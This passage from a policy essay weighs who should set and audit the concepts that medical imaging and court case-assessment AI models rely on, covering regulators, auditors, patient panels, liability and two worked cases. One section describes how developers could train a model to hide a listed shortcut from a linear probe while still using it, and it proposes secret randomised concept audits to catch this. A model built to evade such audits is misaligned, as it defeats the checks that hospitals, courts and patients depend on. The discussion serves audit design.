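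Academic centres could audit commercial products on behalf of smaller hospitals. A centre has less reason to protect a seller's product than its own, provided it has no research contract with that seller. Each hospital would still have to test a few concepts locally because its cameras and patients differ from the centre's.

### A regulator or standards body

Only a regulator can require the same test of every seller, and it answers to a legislature if it chooses badly. Several American proposals would strengthen the federal role. A 2025 report in *JAMA* recommended expanding the FDA's oversight and developing tools to measure effectiveness in clinical settings, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*. Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight.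 Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* reports that the three consider licensing especially important for systems that set their own goals and act without supervision. A licensing office could set concept tests much as a medical board sets examinations.

Rules take years to change, though, and companies design products around them. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that some manufacturers deliberately keep tools outside the FDA's jurisdiction, for example by avoiding explicit medical claims. The Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* says that some developers of clinical decision support leave out useful features, such as specific probabilities, so that their software won't count as a device. Reason attributes this to overregulation. Developers might design around a fixed concept list in the same way.

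A regulator could limit the damage by specifying only a few concepts and focusing on rules of proof, such as requiring positive controls. These rules would need revising less often than a long list.

### An independent auditor

An auditor who examines many products can recognise a shortcut they have already seen in another product. Casper and colleagues argue for giving such auditors much deeper access. But the seller usually picks and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again.

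Evidence from pollution audits suggests that changing who pays auditors can help. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. A model's reliance on a concept is harder to remeasure than pollution, but hospitals or a regulator could pay for concept audits in the same way.

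People with medical or legal authority should decide whether a model may use a patient's age, preferably with the involvement of the people the decision affects. An auditor has no special right to make that decision, even if fully independent.

### A mixed body with affected people

A mixed body can include people who know the disease, the model and the consequences of an error. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a journal editorial, says that patients should take part when explanations are meant to inform shared decisions or help them manage their condition. The case for involving them in choosing the concepts is at least as strong, because they bear the harm from whatever the list omits.

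Such bodies are slow, and one patient among ten professionals may have little influence. Deciding who should represent the people affected is also hard. Patient organisations know a condition well and have staff who can read a technical summary, but some take money from manufacturers. Individual patients know how an error harms them, though a few volunteers may have unusual experiences. Randomly chosen citizens, as on a jury, are better placed to judge how much extra weight a disadvantaged group should get, because most of them have no stake in the answer.

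People often don't know that a model has harmed them, especially patients whose melanoma it missed. A hospital that recruits from its complaints file will therefore hear too much about false alarms. It should also look for patients whose cancer other doctors found later.

Doing the work once for each kind of tool would make the delay more acceptable. The body should include several affected people, pay them and brief them in plain language. They should be able to add a concept to the list themselves and get written reasons if the hospital declines to test it.

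### Whether outcome testing makes the choice unnecessary

Some critics of explainable AI would rather fund testing. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when a doctor is deciding about one patient. They recommend rigorous testing on data from the institution where the model originated and from elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explainability.

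London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* compares AI models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. London argues that a general preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" if a more accurate model would save more patients.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate model benefits patients only if doctors interpret its output well and act on it. Experts are especially prone to reject an algorithm after seeing it make a minor mistake, and more so if they can't see how it works. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good. The paper also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, particularly on structured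 data such as laboratory results.

*To explain or not to explain?* accepts part of London's argument, citing a citizens' jury study in which participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. It also raises doubts about explanations that software adds to a finished model, because these only approximate what the model does, and notes that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

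Most of this argument concerns explanations that a doctor sees next to a patient's result, but a concept audit can happen before any doctor uses the model. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi described an experiment where people were less likely to catch obvious errors from a model that displayed its formula than the same errors from a model that gave no reasons. But she also called for aggressive audits for bias, and said that explanations should help auditors find a model's flaws.

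In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the choice between clinical evaluation and explanation a false dichotomy. For example, an explanation might expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. Cinà worked part-time for the medical AI company Pacmed during the research.

Outcome testing also requires somebody to choose the outcome and the groups of patients to compare. The developer of the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied chose cost as the outcome. Comparing small groups requires a very large study. Suppose a melanoma model is expected to miss 10% of cancers but misses 20% in one group. A standard test with an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs about 86 melanomas from that group. If the group makes up 5% of patients and 2% of its members have melanoma, researchers must follow about 86,000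 patients. An auditor could test the model's response to skin tone with far fewer edited photographs, but these wouldn't show how many cancers the model misses.

The rigorous testing that Ghassemi and colleagues want is also often missing. The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that the FDA has cleared most AI devices through its 510(k) route, which is for products similar to one already on sale and often requires no clinical trial. Harvey (2026) reports in *Sharp focus* that regulators in the UK, the EU and the US have been moving oversight into real-world use this year. He warns that a decline in performance can go unnoticed for months, and that monitoring must be properly enforced and funded.

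An experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would give some review teams a budget for outcome tests alone, and others the same budget to split between outcome tests and a concept audit. All the teams would examine the same models, and the researchers would compare how many harmful faults each group found, how quickly it found them, and how many sound models it rejected. If the concept audits added nothing at equal cost, hospitals should spend the money on following up patients.

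Testing whether explanations help doctors requires a separate experiment. The editorial on human-centric healthcare recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. It also recommends measuring errors caught, time and workload. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should say which task it improves and how people are expected to use it.

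Without such experiments, the best guide to dividing authority over the list is how quickly and fully outcomes become known. Sepsis becomes apparent within days, so outcome tests can determine most of the concepts to audit there. These tests are much weaker for missed melanomas and court decisions, where outcomes become known late or never.

### Keeping part of the list undisclosed

Publishing a concept list is mostly good, because developers can fix the listed faults before they hurt anyone. But a developer might instead train the model so that a linear probe no longer detects ink, even though the model still responds to it in a less obvious way. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

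An auditor can make a listed concept harder to hide by keeping the test images secret and by combining methods. If a developer hides ink from a probe, adding ink to a photograph will still change the melanoma score. But secret images won't help if the developer removes the model's reliance on ink and ignores its reliance on orange stickers because they aren't on the list. To catch that, the auditor also needs to test for concepts it hasn't disclosed.

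Suppose an auditor keeps a reserve of 40 concepts and draws eight at random for each audit. If the model wrongly relies on four of the 40, the chance of drawing at least one of those four is

1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.61, or 61%

If each test detects a fault 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one fault falls to about 51%. Two audits with separate draws raise it to 76%. At those odds, a developer has good reason to look for shortcuts in general rather than only the published ones.

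Developers can fairly object that they can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, so the auditor should publish the kinds of concept in the reserve, such as "anything that identifies the camera, the clinic or earlier treatment". A developer whose model fails should first have to repair it and have it tested again, rather than be fined. Before each audit, the auditor should file the drawn concepts and the pass rule with the regulator.

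The secret concepts can leak, especially if the auditor returns to the same company every year or sends edited images to the company's servers. Running the tests at the hospital or another neutral site reduces the risk. After the audit, the auditor should publish the concepts it used and add new ones to the reserve. Nobody has measured how often developers would game a concept list, so any choice of size for the reserve is a guess.

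### What outsiders may examine

*The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* distinguishes opacity that comes from a model's complexity from opacity that comes from a company's decision to keep its code and data secret. It accepts that sharing code or data may expose trade secrets or sensitive personal information. It also argues that an explanation can be useful without covering the whole decision process, for example by giving only the main factors.

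An auditor can test a model without taking a copy of it. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines, run the auditor's test code there, and share only the results. The auditor then has to confirm that the developer tested the model it sells, for example by sending some of the same images to the hospital's copy and comparing the scores.

Removing patients' names doesn't fully protect their privacy. Cinà and colleagues note that even an explanation can suggest that a particular person's record was in the training data. The auditor can often work with counts instead of individual records, and test the model on images the hospital already holds.

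If a developer still claims secrecy, someone else should decide whether the claim is justified. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice left such disputes to a data protection authority or a court. A regulator could settle disputes over concept audits by examining the disputed material in private. Until it decides, the audit report should mark the concept as "untested because the developer refused access", which would give the developer a reason to cooperate.

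### Who becomes responsible

Clinicians may hesitate to sign a concept list if they think they'll be blamed for whatever it misses. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals, names liability as one barrier to adopting AI. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes liability as unresolved when an algorithm that changes over time causes harm.

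An American patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor fell below the professional standard of care, and following a model's advice isn't automatically a defence. Patients can also sue the manufacturer, but they have to show that a fault in the model caused the injury. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. The 510(k) route, which most AI devices take, doesn't usually give manufacturers that protection.

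Either side in a lawsuit could use a concept audit as evidence under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

Lawyers answer to their clients and to disciplinary bodies for work they do with AI, and American judges have fined lawyers for citing invented cases. Product liability mainly covers injury and damaged property, so a client who loses a lawsuit because of a bad memo would usually have to sue the lawyer. The lawyer's contract with the software company may limit how much the lawyer can recover from it. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial decisions, so a litigant's main remedy is an appeal.

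An auditor's liability is harder to predict. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that national law determines whether a certifier must compensate patients. The German woman who brought that case lost, but French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland liable to other women in 2021.

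Each party should sign only for its own choice, so that responsibility doesn't shift to whoever signs last. A radiologist who accepts that a model may use bone density is giving a medical opinion, not vouching for the probe. The hospital should cover the legal costs of staff and patients who serve on the body. It shouldn't expect the signed list to protect it in every case, since a record that it refused to test skin tone after patients asked would help a claimant.

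### A split of powers

No party does well in every row of the comparison, so it makes sense to give each one the part of the work it does best.

| Power | For a hospital's imaging tool | For a court's case-assessment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Set a short minimum list and rules of proof | Medical device regulator | Legislature or the judges' rule-making body |
| Disclose artefacts and run automated discovery | Developer | Developer |
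| Help set harm weights | Patients | Litigants whose cases are over |
| Say which reliance is acceptable | Radiologists | Lawyers from both sides and retired judges |
| Run the tests and add undisclosed concepts | Independent validator | Independent validator |
| Decide on release | Chief medical officer | Court administration |

The professionals should state what they will accept before they see the audit results. Otherwise, a hospital that has already paid for a tool could find reasons to accept any result. The validator needs the expertise, independence and influence that bank supervisors require for effective challenge.

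Splitting authority over the list among so many parties could leave nobody responsible, and each handover adds delay. One named person should therefore make the final decision and publish the reasons.

### A hospital's purchased imaging tool

Suppose a hospital buys a model that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that radiologists read those scans first. The regulator's minimum list covers the training target, race, sex, age, hospital of origin and traces of earlier treatment. The developer discloses that many patients with collapsed lungs in the training data already had chest drains. Patients help weigh the harm of a delayed diagnosis against the harm of a false alarm that pushes someone else down the queue.

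The radiologists accept the tool's reliance on the visible edge of the lung but reject its reliance on drains, because a patient with a drain is already being treated and the tool is supposed to find patients who aren't. The validator adds an undisclosed concept, the label for a portable scanner. Staff use portable scanners for patients too ill to move.

The model passes the test for drains, but its scores rise when the portable label is present. One radiologist argues that the label is useful evidence of serious illness. Another replies that it gives no information about the lung and pushes walking patients down the queue. The validator can cover the label on existing scans and count how many walking patients would move up. The radiologists can then discuss that number, and the hospital could decide to hide the label from the model.

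The regulator could refuse clearance or order the product off the market, but the chief medical officer has the most practical power, since they can refuse to switch the tool on. The validator can block release only if a law or the purchase contract requires its approval. The developer can obstruct the audit by withholding access, so the contract should treat refused access as a failed audit. Patients would have no veto, but the chief medical officer should have to answer their objections in writing.

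Today the process would probably not get started, because the FDA has published no minimum concept list and the seller of a popular product can refuse the terms. Hospitals that buy as a group would have more bargaining power, and an academic centre could supply the validator. Disagreement among the radiologists could also delay adoption, which harms patients if the tool is good. The hospital could set a 60-day limit, after which the chief medical officer decides. Until then, it can run the tool without showing the radiologists its scores, and compare those scores with their findings.

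### A court's case-assessment tool

Suppose a civil court licenses a language model that reads both sides' filings and advises the judge on how strong each claim is. The minimum list includes protected traits, parties' names, document formatting and whether each party has a lawyer.

The last of these would cause trouble. People without lawyers often leave out important facts, so the model may score their filings lower because the filings are weaker. It may also penalise plain wording, which would favour people who can afford a lawyer. The validator can separate the two explanations by testing the model on the same facts in a lawyer's wording and in a layperson's. Lawyers may still disagree about which other facts the model should be allowed to use, and the retired judges can only give an opinion, because an appeal court has final authority on the law.

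Courts also need a different rule for undisclosed concepts, because parties should be able to see and answer whatever may influence the judge. The validator should therefore publish every concept it tested, with the results, before any judge uses the tool in a real case.

The court administration could refuse the licence, and a legislature could ban the tool. In the EU, national authorities will also have powers over the tool once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. An individual judge could ignore the tool's output but couldn't stop colleagues from using the tool. An appeal court could overturn a judgment, but only if a litigant knew about the tool and could afford to appeal.

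The most likely point of disagreement is who appoints the validator. The court administration would be controlling the review of its own purchase, and judges may object that appointment by a government department threatens their independence. A judicial council that didn't buy the tool would be a better choice, as long as it could suspend the licence. An unfinished audit is also a stronger reason to keep a tool out of a court than out of a hospital, because a silent trial in court can show only whether the model agrees with the judge, while one in a hospital can show whether the imaging tool finds collapsed lungs.
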